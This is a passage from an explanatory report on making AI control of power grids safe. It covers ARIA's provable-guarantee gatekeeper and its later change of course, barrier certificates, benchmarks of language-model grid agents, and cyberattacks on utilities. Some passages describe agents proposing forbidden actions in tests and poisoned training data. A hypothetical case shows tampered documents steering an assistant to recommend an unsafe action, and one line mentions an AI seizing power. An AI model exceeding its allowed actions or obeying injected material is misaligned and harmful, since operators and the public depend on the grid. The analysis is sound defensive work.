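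They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that an AI has learned, which experts test or fully audit | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
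| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges, or plain language that an AI interprets | Exact rules for limited properties, or logic that uses learned concepts | Exact rules for comprehensive safety, or for everything people want |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or sets of tests | Automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every case if they ran for ever | Known coverage after a finite time, a sound limit on the chance of failure, or a proof that people can read |

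A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The search that Uesato and colleagues used to make a simulated humanoid fall would be at about level 4. The bounds that Giraud and colleagues proved for optimal power flow come close to level 9. But a high level for one component does not make up for a low level for another, because a perfect proof about a simulator that nobody understands gives little reason for confidence in the real grid.

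The levels for world models also need careful interpretation. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers build by hand for well-understood settings to reach level 4 or 5. But engineers also built the model of South Australia's grid, and in 2016 it lacked the turbine setting that led to the blackout.

### A gatekeeper for a power grid

David Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research. His 2024 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme describes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only once there is a proof that the system will stay within agreed limits.

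For a power grid, the process would start with the world model. General-purpose AI models would read technical drawings, spreadsheets and scientific papers, and propose equations for the grid's lines, generators, storage and demand. Engineers would correct and audit these equations, which must be readable because every later step depends on them.

The engineers and the AI would then express the safety requirements mathematically. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives two examples: voltage must never drop below a stated level, and the grid must always have a stated number of minutes of backup power. The thesis also proposes a limit on the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. "Doing nothing" needs a definition here, because a grid that nobody controls soon fails. A sensible definition would be leaving the grid under conventional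 control.

Next, the developers would adapt a large AI model into a smaller network that controls this one grid and is easier to verify. They would also prepare a backup controller. Another AI would search for a proof that the main controller meets the specification. Whenever it found a case in which the controller fails, the controller would train further on that case. Once it found a proof, it would write a certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof.

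The controller would go into service only after passing verification. A monitor would then compare the grid's measurements with the model's assumptions and switch to the backup controller if they diverged. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a controller for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or hand over control. A shorter period makes the proof easier because small uncertainties have less time to grow.

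The value of such a guarantee depends heavily on the specification. In Spain and Portugal the voltage rose too high, so a controller proven to keep it above a lower limit could still have allowed the blackout. Dalrymple offered the lower limit only as an illustration, and an engineer would set an upper limit as well. But he was writing weeks after the blackout, when the Spanish experts he cited suspected fluctuating renewable output and problems with synchronisation. A team writing its specification then might have focused on the wrong quantity.

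### Proofs that are easier to check than to find

A direct proof about a neural network that controls a whole grid may be infeasible, as Ammann acknowledges in the programme's current plan. One alternative is to use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system such that the number never increases as the system changes.

Take the simplified 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds. Let f be the difference between its frequency and 50 Hz, and let p be the surplus of power as a fraction of the grid's total, which is negative in a shortage. The swing equation gives

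df/dt = 6.25p

Suppose that batteries respond to both quantities, so that

dp/dt = −0.1f − 0.2p

The batteries add power faster the lower the frequency and the larger the shortage. The specification requires the frequency to stay within 0.8 Hz of normal after any sudden loss of up to 10% of the power. A simulation would test one size of loss at a time. Instead, consider

V = 0.1f² + 6.25p²

Its rate of change is

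dV/dt = 0.2f × 6.25p + 12.5p × (−0.1f − 0.2p) = −2.5p²

This is never positive, so V never rises. Immediately after the loss, f is zero and p is no lower than −0.1, so V is at most 0.0625. At 0.8 Hz from normal, V is at least 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064. The grid cannot reach that state without V rising, so the frequency never falls to 49.2 Hz after any loss of up to 10%. A function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones in this way is called a barrier certificate.

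A reader can check this proof in a few minutes, but finding V required knowing the equations and choosing the right coefficients. Nobody could guess such a formula for a real grid under a learned controller. A neural certificate instead uses a neural network to learn V. The training program samples many states and adjusts the network wherever V rises or fails to separate safe states from unsafe ones. A verifier then checks the conditions for every state in the region, including those between the samples. If it finds a state that breaks them, the training program adds it to the training data and the process repeats. Nobody needs to understand the finished network, because the proof depends only on whether the conditions hold.

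If disturbances are random, V may sometimes rise, but it must not rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale. If V is also never negative, the chance that it ever reaches a level L is at most its starting value divided by L. So if V starts at 1 and is at least 1,000 in every unsafe state, the chance of ever entering one is at most one in 1,000. ARIA's list of funded projects includes one on these certificates, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham.

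Checking can still take a lot of computation. A crude check might divide the range of each variable into 100 steps, which gives 10,000 cells for two variables but 10^20 for ten. Good verifiers avoid most of this work, but a national grid has thousands of variables.

The certificate also applies only to the equations in the model. With the batteries in the example, a 10% loss lowers the frequency to about 49.3 Hz. But if wind and solar plants have replaced many of the spinning machines, so that the inertia constant is really 2 seconds, the frequency falls to about 49.0 Hz and breaks the specification, even though the proof is correct.

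### What ARIA set out to do

ARIA gave the programme £59 million and divided it into three areas. The first would produce languages and software for writing world models and checking proofs. The second would develop machine learning to build models, train controllers and find proofs about them. The third would apply the results to real industries.

The programme's ambition went well beyond power grids. The 2024 thesis treated the race to build advanced AI as a game between rival powers, which could either use such AI freely or agree to use it only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In a simplified model, agreeing was a rational choice if the research took less than about 15 years and systems with guarantees kept more than about 5% of the economic value of unrestricted ones. A successful demonstration was meant to persuade governments that both conditions were realistic. Because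 the thresholds come from the model's assumptions, they show what the programme hoped to change but don't predict how governments would behave.

In August 2024, ARIA called for applications projects and offered £5.4 million to about ten pilot teams. It suggested projects on real-time power dispatch, demand forecasting, and keeping grid models up to date as people install rooftop solar panels. The pilots were meant to learn what customers needed, collect data and write test problems by hand, with proofs that a controller was safe to come later. The most ambitious goal was for an operator in some industry to be using the technology in practice by 2028.

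PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a pilot for the edge of the British grid. The plan is to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries with programs that learn by trial and error to work together. It says the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting such programs. The team planned a series of increasingly difficult test problems, a platform for training and comparing controllers, and an extension for the gatekeeper.

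The project lists two main results from 2026. One is GradMAP, a training method that coordinates large numbers of devices while accounting for network limits and uncertainty. The other is a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady a grid's frequency by using a learned controller to change their processors' power limits in real time. Both could be useful, but PSAL Oxford does not present either as a proof of safety.

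### The change of course

ARIA planned to fund one non-profit body to do the machine-learning work, through a single grant of £18 million with applications due by 1 October 2025. Close to that deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon exist anyway. ARIA stopped the process after its chief technology officer asked what would happen if they ended it immediately.

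ARIA's programme page confirms that it then decided not to go ahead with the second phase of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. The original call had listed this phase at £8.4 million in one place and £8.2 million in another, for two to four full-time teams. ARIA let the pilots run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well.

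The revised thesis of May 2026 moves the £18 million from machine learning to the tools. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as the programme's director, judges in it that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Energy remains on the list of later uses, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

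The new grants are also much larger than those for the ten pilots, which averaged about £540,000 each. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists grants of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified security software.

This reverses ARIA's choice in its 2024 call, which left verified software out of its applications because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable, and the agency wanted to change minds about physical systems. ARIA also noted there that software suits a simpler gatekeeper, since the specification can contain the world model. Its reasons for the new priority are that results come faster in information technology and that its tools could help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects. ARIA does not say that the idea failed on power grids.

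The programme did not test the main claim about grids either, so it remains a proposal. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, which was supposed to produce a learned controller for a complex system that had verified safety limits and also outperformed uncertified controllers, at least in simulation. It also cancelled the second applications phase, which was supposed to turn such work into a product.

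### A proof is no surer than its model

Let R mean that the world model is right in every respect that matters, and W that it is wrong. The total chance of harm is then

P(harm) = P(harm given R) × P(R) + P(harm given W) × P(W)

No probability exceeds 1, so

P(harm) ≤ P(harm given R) + P(W)

Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a blackout is at most one in a billion if the model is right, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. The real chance of a blackout is then at most 0.01 + 0.000000001, or about 1%. Proving a bound a thousand times lower would still leave the total at about 1%.

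Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument about scientific estimates in "Probing the Improbable" (2010). When experts calculate an extremely small risk, the chance of a flaw in their theory, model or arithmetic is often far larger than the risk they report. The paper's main example was the assurance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth.

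The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. More precise calculations based on the same assumption would not have corrected the prediction.

Dalrymple mentions that safety standards for nuclear plants often require less than a one-in-10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. If a grid controller had to meet this standard through the bound alone, engineers would need to be more than 99.99% sure of their grid model. Few could honestly claim that much confidence, and it is hard to see how they would measure it.

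The real risk may be much lower than the bound, which assumes that every error in the model leads to harm. If only one serious model error in 100 caused a blackout, a 1% chance of such an error would add one in 10,000 to the risk. Monitors and backup controllers are valuable because they reduce P(harm given W), which the proof does not affect.

Dalrymple and colleagues address the problem in a footnote. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, the specification should hold throughout with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For a controller that decides every five minutes, if ε is one in a million, the guarantee has about a 90% chance of holding for a year. Raising that chance to 99.9% would require an ε of about one in 100 million. Real model errors also tend to persist. The Australian model lacked the turbine setting on every calm day before the storm,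 and the omission had no visible effect on those days.

### Can the model be good enough?

Andrew Dickson makes the critics' case in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024). He argues that proofs apply to symbols, not physical objects, so a proof about the physical world is at best a proof about an approximation of it, and the approximation gets worse with time. He adds that a model needs accurate data about the present state of the world, which is hard to get for anything as complicated as a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, writing that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

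The broadest reply from supporters of formal guarantees is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. A regulator can then dispute a particular equation, which is an advantage over a controller whose assumptions are hidden in its training data. But the Blue Cut fire in California exposed the inverters' measurement error, which a proof based on the manufacturers' specifications could have missed. Supporters therefore still need tests on real equipment, which can reveal facts that nobody wrote down.

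They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must live in a world predictable enough to model. This reply is weaker, at least for infrastructure, because an ordinary mistake can black out a grid even in a world that is not that predictable. It may still hold for an AI that seizes power deliberately.

Conservative models are a more practical answer. In the battery example, engineers who are unsure of the inertia can prove that the limit holds for every inertia constant from 2 to 4 seconds. The same kind of certificate works if the batteries respond twice as strongly to frequency, with 0.2f in place of 0.1f. This extra caution may require the utility to buy more batteries, and it doesn't account for facts that the model leaves out.

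Checking the model while the system runs could catch some omissions. If the frequency fell twice as fast as the model predicted, a monitor could infer that inertia was too low and call for more reserves. But some errors appear only in an emergency, when a monitor may have just seconds to act, as it would have in South Australia.

Critics also object that people cannot specify what they want, because harm is a vague idea and a strong optimiser can exploit any measurable stand-in for it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this a serious difficulty, but one that most approaches to AI safety share. They hope that AI systems will help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. Most limits on a power grid are easy to state, but whose power to cut first is a political choice, and a proof can only confirm that a controller follows that choice.

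Narrower systems avoid much of this trouble. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building computers that provably reject anyone without the right credentials, or chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. They consider such products worthwhile even if the larger plan fails. A grid operator could start with the batteries at one substation, where a few engineers can inspect all the wiring and settings.

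### What AI-written proofs would change

The remaining objection is that the proofs would take too much work. Proving even simple properties of ordinary software has required a great deal of skilled labour, and a grid under a learned controller is far more complicated. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of this labour. They propose training a system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it act only on a proof-checking program, so that it would know little about the outside world and have no direct way to affect it.

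The checker makes this less risky because it rejects a false proof whoever wrote it. ARIA adds that a proof is harder to cheat on than a set of tests because it has to cover every case.

Easier proofs would reduce the first term of the bound, P(harm given R), but leave P(W) unchanged. Ammann therefore expects that as proofs become easier, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still audit. The programme is funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and show reviewers the cases in which a model behaves oddly. It is uncertain how much these tools can achieve, and Ammann lists the reliability of the AI systems themselves among the open questions.

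Using AI to write the world model as well would save more labour, but it would make the audit more important. The checker would accept a valid proof even if it rested on the AI's misunderstanding of the grid.

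## General-purpose AI agents in infrastructure operations

The AI systems that would draft equations for a grid and search for proofs are mostly large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. They can answer questions, write code and follow instructions on almost any subject. With access to software tools, a language model becomes an AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions. Researchers are now building such agents to help grid engineers, but most of the safety methods described so far were designed for much narrower systems.

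### What carries over from narrow controllers

Giraud and colleagues could prove bounds on what their networks would do because a narrow controller receives a fixed list of numbers, each within known limits. A general-purpose agent receives text instead. If its vocabulary has 100,000 word fragments, a ten-fragment request has 10^50 possible forms, and upper and lower limits can't separate the sensible ones from the rest. Changing "connect" to "disconnect" reverses a request, while rewording the whole sentence may leave its meaning intact.

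The agent's actions are just as open-ended. It chooses a tool, fills in the settings, reads the result and chooses again. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) points out that errors can accumulate in this loop and that some actions are irreversible. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step study without a mistake only 67% of the time.

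Size rules out a direct proof, because the best verifiers already struggle with transformers millions of times smaller than a large language model.

Even with a much better verifier, engineers would need an exact specification to verify an agent against, such as "Keep every voltage within 5% of normal after the loss of any one line". An engineer would understand "Help the night shift deal with the voltage problem in the north", but it is not an exact specification. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Kohli asked what language anyone could use to specify the behaviour of a system that can work on any problem. He thought human language suited human concepts, and that a very different intelligence would need either a translator or a design that made it share those concepts. Today's agents are easy to instruct because they accept English, but English is too vague to serve as the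 specification for a proof.

Other methods transfer better to agents. A safety filter checks a command regardless of what produced it, so it works as well for an agent as for a small neural network. Testing still works, but the tester has to guess which requests engineers will make and how often.

### A language model in front of a solver

In most prototypes for grids, the language model interprets the request and plans the work, while a conventional program called a solver does the calculations, to avoid relying on the model's arithmetic. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles, 2026) surveyed five agents built for grids and found that they had nearly the same parts. Each stores the state of the grid, looks up technical documents, keeps earlier results and has a component that checks and summarises the answer. Four of the five also send commands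 to a solver.

One of the five is GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes one agent for optimal power flow and another for contingency analysis, with a planner and a coordinator to divide the work between them. Standing instructions tell the language model never to invent a solver's results. Every number in an answer is supposed to match an entry in the stored output, so that an engineer can trace it.

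*X-GridAgent* (Wen and Chen, 2025) describes a similar system from Texas A&M University with three layers. The planning layer turns a request into a list of tasks, the coordination layer passes results from one task to the next, and the action layer chooses and runs the tools. After each tool call, the language model judges whether the task is complete.

Systems differ in how much checking they do. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), one component plans corrective actions, and another runs a new analysis afterwards and then approves or reverses the changes. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) rates this verification as partial. It also lists PowerGraph-LLM, in which the language model predicts the power flow itself, without a trusted solver.

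### One contingency study, step by step

Jin and colleagues and Wen and Chen both published contingency studies of the same standard test grid, which has 118 buses.

When a user asked GridMind for a contingency analysis, the language model called a tool that found the cheapest generator settings for the intact grid. It then called another that disconnected each of the 173 lines and 13 transformers in turn and recalculated the flows. None of the 186 outages overloaded anything, but many pushed voltages outside their limits, causing 665 violations in total. The model picked out four lines and a transformer as the most critical, ran detailed checks on some of them, and recommended measures such as adding capacitors where voltage fell lowest.

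Before GridMind began analysing outages, its own checks found that demand was 4,242 megawatts but the generators in the summary produced only 3,868. It had probably left out the generator that balances the system, which the solver stores in a separate table. GridMind counted 53 generators, while Jin and colleagues list 54 for this grid. The agent reported the gap of about 374 megawatts and advised the user to resolve it before relying on fine margins. But it did not find the cause, and it went on to analyse 186 outages and recommend new equipment.

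The results also depended on the language model. Jin and colleagues repeated the study with six models, and the runs took between 25 and 93 seconds. Five models gave the same five critical elements and a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, gave a list that differed in one element and a worst overload of 165%. They had no reference answer to show which ranking was better. The published transcript reports no overloads, so it must come from a different calculation than those that produced the 137% and 165% figures.

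X-GridAgent received a different request, to find the five most heavily loaded lines and test the loss of each. The model divided this into three tasks. It ran a power flow, retrieved the five highest loadings, and called the contingency tool for each line. It reported one voltage violation after the loss of line 6, one after the loss of line 7, and none for the other three.

For line 6, X-GridAgent and GridMind both put the voltage at bus 37 at 93.9% of normal, but they reported different numbers of problems. X-GridAgent applied a minimum voltage of 94% and reported one violation, while GridMind applied a minimum of 95% and listed four buses with low voltage. Neither is wrong, but an engineer who reads only the summary will learn of one problem or four, depending on a limit not specified in the request.

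The choice of lines matters more, because the five most heavily loaded lines do not include line 171, whose loss lowers the voltage at bus 117 to 92.9%, the lowest in GridMind's detailed checks. X-GridAgent gives the same figure when a user asks about line 171 by name. Its answer about the five lines was correct, but anyone who took it as a check of the grid's weak points would have missed a worse one, line 171.

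### What the benchmarks found

Wen and Chen ran 11 requests 30 times each and got the right answer every time. These 330 successes are weaker evidence of reliability than 330 different requests would have given, because they repeat the same 11 with the model set to vary its answers as little as possible. If the 11 requests were a random sample of what engineers ask, the results would still be compatible with failure on about 24% of new requests.

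Tsybina and colleagues, two of whom work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, built a typical agent and gave it harder problems. They measured each problem's difficulty by the number of separate operations it required. The table compares their results with others, including those of *Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes a system for assessing whether new customers or generators can connect to a grid. This system is separate from GridMind, despite the similar name.

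| Source | Task | Language model | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and Chen | 11 requests, 30 runs each | GPT-5 | 330 of 330 |
| *Grid-Mind* | Connection studies, developers' own tests | Not specific to one model | 49 of 56 |
| Tsybina and colleagues | Level 1: find every bus that can take a new load | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 of 20 |
| Tsybina and colleagues | Level 1 | GPT-5.4 | 20 of 20 |
| Tsybina and colleagues | Level 2: test a new generator at every bus | Both | 40 of 40 |
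| Tsybina and colleagues | Levels 3 to 6: single and double outages, reserves, remedies | Both | None |

The successes at levels 1 and 2 were on grids with 100 and 1,000 buses. Grids with 10,000 or more produced no results because the code around the language model was slow and there was more data than the model could read at once. A later version of the software can handle the easier tasks with 10,000 buses.

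The Level 3 task was to run the N-1 test in the area around a new load. GPT-5.4 spent its effort working out what counted as a contingency and never sent one to the solver. DeepSeek V4 Pro only listed the outages to test. GridMind completed a larger N-1 study a year earlier with older models, because its developers had written a tool that runs the whole study. A high success rate may therefore reflect the tools more than the language model.

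At level 1, the new load was 100 megawatts of ordinary power and 10 megavars of reactive power, and DeepSeek V4 Pro left out the reactive part in half its attempts. It then detected the omission and started a corrected study. But the software that saved old results did not record reactive load, so it treated the new study as a repeat and returned the wrong answer again. When either model made unrequested recommendations, they did not reliably match the solver's figures.

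*PowerBench* (2026) points to a similar weakness. Leading language models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to analyse several together. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed.

A harder test is a grid for which the power-flow calculation finds no solution, often a sign that voltage would collapse. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico et al., 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 46 such cases on each of two grids. An agent could adjust a generator's voltage setting, switch a capacitor or reactor, or change a transformer's voltage ratio by moving its tap. Agents that could test their ideas by running the calculation generally did better than models that had to give their whole plan at once. Dividing the work among several agents raised the cost but did not consistently improve the results. Some runs never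 found a solution, while others ran out of time, proposed forbidden actions or failed to submit their answer in the required form.

To succeed in this test, an agent had to keep generators within their power limits, but it did not have to keep voltages acceptable. Mansutti and colleagues scored voltages separately. They ran each combination of model, set-up and case only once, so the results don't show how consistently an agent would solve the same case.

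*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) measures a more dangerous mistake, the "false-safe conclusion", in which an agent treats an unsafe case as safe without a calculation to support it. The agents, which used GPT-5.5 and three smaller models, had to find the worst double outages on a 39-bus grid, but each could check only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Checking 80 pairs at random would find one or two of the worst 20. Agents could lose marks for missing dangerous pairs, checking the same pair twice or failing to submit what they had found.

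Even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of 62%, because 52 pairs count as dangerous and an agent can submit only 20. The calculation also leaves out voltage, although voltage problems caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

Some benchmarks guard against persuasive but wrong answers. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a fixed program scores the agent's answer by recalculating the physics and ignores its explanation. Language-model judges are less reliable. During X-GridAgent's development, one passed an answer that omitted which outage had caused a voltage violation, and a human expert had to point out the omission.

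All of these tests ran in simulators, on standard or artificial grids. Tsybina and colleagues based their agent on one that *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) describes as a research platform for planning. No published result shows a language-model agent operating a transmission grid, so there is no field record for estimating how often one would fail.

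### Whether a solver can contain the risk

Many designers would argue that an agent's mistakes matter little if its actions must pass through a checked solver before they reach the equipment. The solver applies the same equations whether the agent is competent, confused or hostile, and a persuasive explanation does not change the result. Separate software can also restrict what the agent may do. In the test by Mansutti and colleagues, each action could change only one device by one step, and the software rejected anything else. The agent could not disconnect a line or a customer. Limits in software that the agent cannot change are much safer than written instructions, since some failed runs in that test involved actions that the rules did not allow.

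Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call this general approach bounded deployment, in which an agent has limited permissions and connections, people approve important actions, and those actions can be undone. This is a strong safeguard for actions that the solver models. However, the limits have to cover sequences of steps as well as single steps. One step changes a generator's voltage setting by 1% of normal, so an agent could change it by 10% in ten steps if the generator's own limits allowed it.

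However, the agent still chooses which question to ask, which data to use and when to act. In the case of the omitted reactive load, the solver correctly calculated the effect of a load that nobody was planning to connect. A solver also gives no warning about an outage that the agent never submits, such as the loss of line 171 in the study of the five busiest lines. And a correct result can go out of date. In Ohio in 2003, a study based on the grid at 15:04 would have been wrong by 15:06, because the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05.

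Some bad advice would pass the check because it concerns something the solver does not model. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which someone tampers with an assistant's reference documents, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible action, and a hurried operator accepts it. If that action changed the settings of protective relays, which mattered greatly in the 2003 blackout, an ordinary power-flow study would show no difference because it does not simulate relays.

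Utilities can take some of these choices away from the agent. An ordinary program could run the full N-1 test on fresh measurements after every proposed change, whatever the agent had asked for. At a tenth of a second per case, testing all 186 outages on the 118-bus grid would take about 19 seconds. The program would catch line 171 every time. It would also catch a missing load if it took its data from meters instead of the agent.

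The approach works if there is a complete list of cases and time to run them all. On a large grid, there may not be time to run every combination of several outages, so a person or a program has to choose which to run. Requiring a person to approve each of an agent's actions suits planning studies that take weeks, but it may be too slow in an emergency. Most of the collapse in Spain and Portugal took 78 seconds, while GridMind's contingency study took up to 93 seconds, not counting the time a person would need to read the result.

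## Cyberattacks and provably correct software

A controller that decides every five minutes and fails on one decision in 10.5 million will fail by chance about once a century. An attacker who knows which conditions make it fail, and can create them, can cause a failure at any time.

The failure rate in ordinary service weights f(x), the chance of failure under condition x, by how often x occurs. Against a well-informed attacker those frequencies no longer matter, and the chance of failure becomes

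maximum over x in A of f(x)

where A is the set of conditions the attacker can create. If one of those conditions always causes a failure, the chance rises from one in 10.5 million to 1. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, draw the same contrast for software in general. Makers of safety-critical software have some idea of what random, independent failures cost, but an intelligent adversary can steer a system into its failures on purpose.

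Spare components are also less useful against an attacker. Independent faults would almost never disable three lines on the same afternoon, but an intruder who can remotely open one line's circuit breaker can probably open the others, and the N-1 criterion covers only the loss of one.

### Attacks on the AI itself

An attacker can deceive an AI controller with false measurements, as the learned adversary of Tjhay and colleagues did on a simulated grid.

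Attackers can also interfere before the controller enters service, by poisoning the data it learns from. Utility Dive reports that CESER, the US Energy Department's cybersecurity office, has warned about this. Altered records could teach a model a false picture of normal operation, or keep a program that checks oil and gas equipment for wear from ever calling for maintenance. Ordinary testing might not expose the change. If the attacker hides one kind of wear that makes up 1% of cases, the program's measured accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, and it doesn't fall at all if the test data come from the same poisoned records.

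Suppliers give attackers a third way in. Thapa and colleagues count everything an AI system depends on as part of its supply chain, including data, network weights, code libraries, cloud services and updates. One compromised supplier could therefore affect many otherwise unconnected utilities. Staff may also add suppliers that nobody has vetted. According to POWER magazine, the security company CrowdStrike found more than 1,800 AI applications running on its customers' systems, many without approval from a security team.

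So far the evidence for these attacks on grids consists of warnings and simulations. The best-known cyberattacks that cut off customers' power took place in Ukraine and went through conventional control systems.

### Attacks with AI on ordinary equipment

Those control systems are part of operational technology, the computers and controllers that directly run physical equipment. In Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), experts say AI has reduced the time and expertise hackers need to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses, though it hasn't fundamentally changed how they break in. More people can therefore attempt an attack.

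AI also helps defenders, but they may find it harder to afford. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the most capable AI systems are expensive to run, so a defender may be unable to use them on every computer system that needs protection, while an attacker can pick a few targets. If a thorough search for vulnerabilities cost $1,000 per system, a utility with 10,000 systems would have to spend $10 million to search them all, but an attacker could search 20 of them for $20,000.

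Two events in the summer of 2026 raised concern. In July, a cyberattack disrupted a British power plant. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) quotes the government as confirming that the incident affected a "small-scale energy generator" and never put the wider energy system at risk. The four-day shutdown and the link to Iran are less certain, and Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports* attributes both to newspaper reports. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) adds that a coordinated attack hit more than 30 American water utilities at around the same time. It also quotes a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who noted that nobody had released any information about how the attack on the plant worked. We therefore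 can't tell from this case whether AI made a difference.

On 26 August, the US president declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system (power stations and the high-voltage network). The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) warns that such equipment might contain digital backdoors, though it names no incident in which anyone used one. The order prohibits new purchases and installations of foreign equipment only when the energy secretary finds both a link to certain foreign governments and an unacceptable risk. It also lets the secretary require utilities to isolate or replace equipment they already have. The detailed rules are due by late December.

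The order covers software, updates and remote access as well as hardware, so it could apply to a compromised AI supplier. However, it excludes local distribution networks, which connect most of the batteries and thermostats that virtual power plants control. Its future is also uncertain. TechRadar's *Trump signs order banning some foreign equipment from US energy grid* describes an almost identical 2020 order, which the next president suspended within a year and the Energy Department later revoked.

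### How large an attack could be

In 2015, a Russian military unit hacked into Ukraine's grid and left over 200,000 people without power for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). A second attack, in December 2016, cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. The United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026).

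In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. By its estimate, that is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the 2015 outage lasted six hours, 200,000 people lost a total of 1.2 million person-hours of power. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, or 14,000 times as much.

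The damage estimate is also plausible. It comes to about $143 per person per day. The 2003 blackout, which lasted about a day for many people, cost the United States $80 to $200 per person affected, counting Canadians. The number of people is also close to that in a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's of London, described by the Council on Foreign Relations, in which an attack on generators leaves 93 million Americans without power.

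GovAI considered two ways to cause such an outage. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or start a cascading blackout and then keep the power from coming back. GovAI found that the main constraint was the capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. It found no single technical obstacle that AI might remove.

AI could still weaken this constraint by making each attack more reliable. If an attacker had to succeed at 50 separate targets, a 90% chance at each would give only about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at all of them. A 99% chance at each would raise that to about 61%. These numbers are invented, and a real attacker might not need every target, but the example illustrates how small gains in reliability can greatly increase the chance that a large operation succeeds.

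The variety of American infrastructure matters for the same reason. An attacker who wants a national blackout has to deal with many companies and many kinds of equipment, and would have an easier time if every company bought the same supplier's controller. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, which counts more than 7,300 power plants, regards the energy sector's scale, age and fragmentation as weaknesses, and they do make defence harder.

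GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for expensive precautions tailored to it. An AI system that let unskilled groups carry out such an attack would probably be more dangerous in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to launch one, but fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside active conflict. That restraint may not last, because, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* points out, stealthier attacks are harder to trace and so reduce the threat of retaliation.

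Attacks that cause $10 billion of damage appear much easier than attacks that cause $100 billion, and GovAI suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold for action. This seems right, because the 2003 blackout may have cost that much without any attacker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a scenario in which one of the world's most capable hacking organisations cuts off about a million customers and causes billions of dollars in losses, which is also well below GovAI's $100 billion figure.

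### What the seL4 proof covers

Many cyberattacks exploit programming errors. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program accepts more data than it has reserved space for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. A skilled attacker can craft the excess so that the computer runs it as instructions. Mathematicians can prove that a program contains no such errors, much as they can prove a bound on a neural network's output.

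The best-known program with such a proof is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small part of an operating system that must run with full control over the computer. It gives each program its own memory, passes messages between programs and controls which resources each may use. If an attacker takes over the kernel, no other protection on that computer is reliable.

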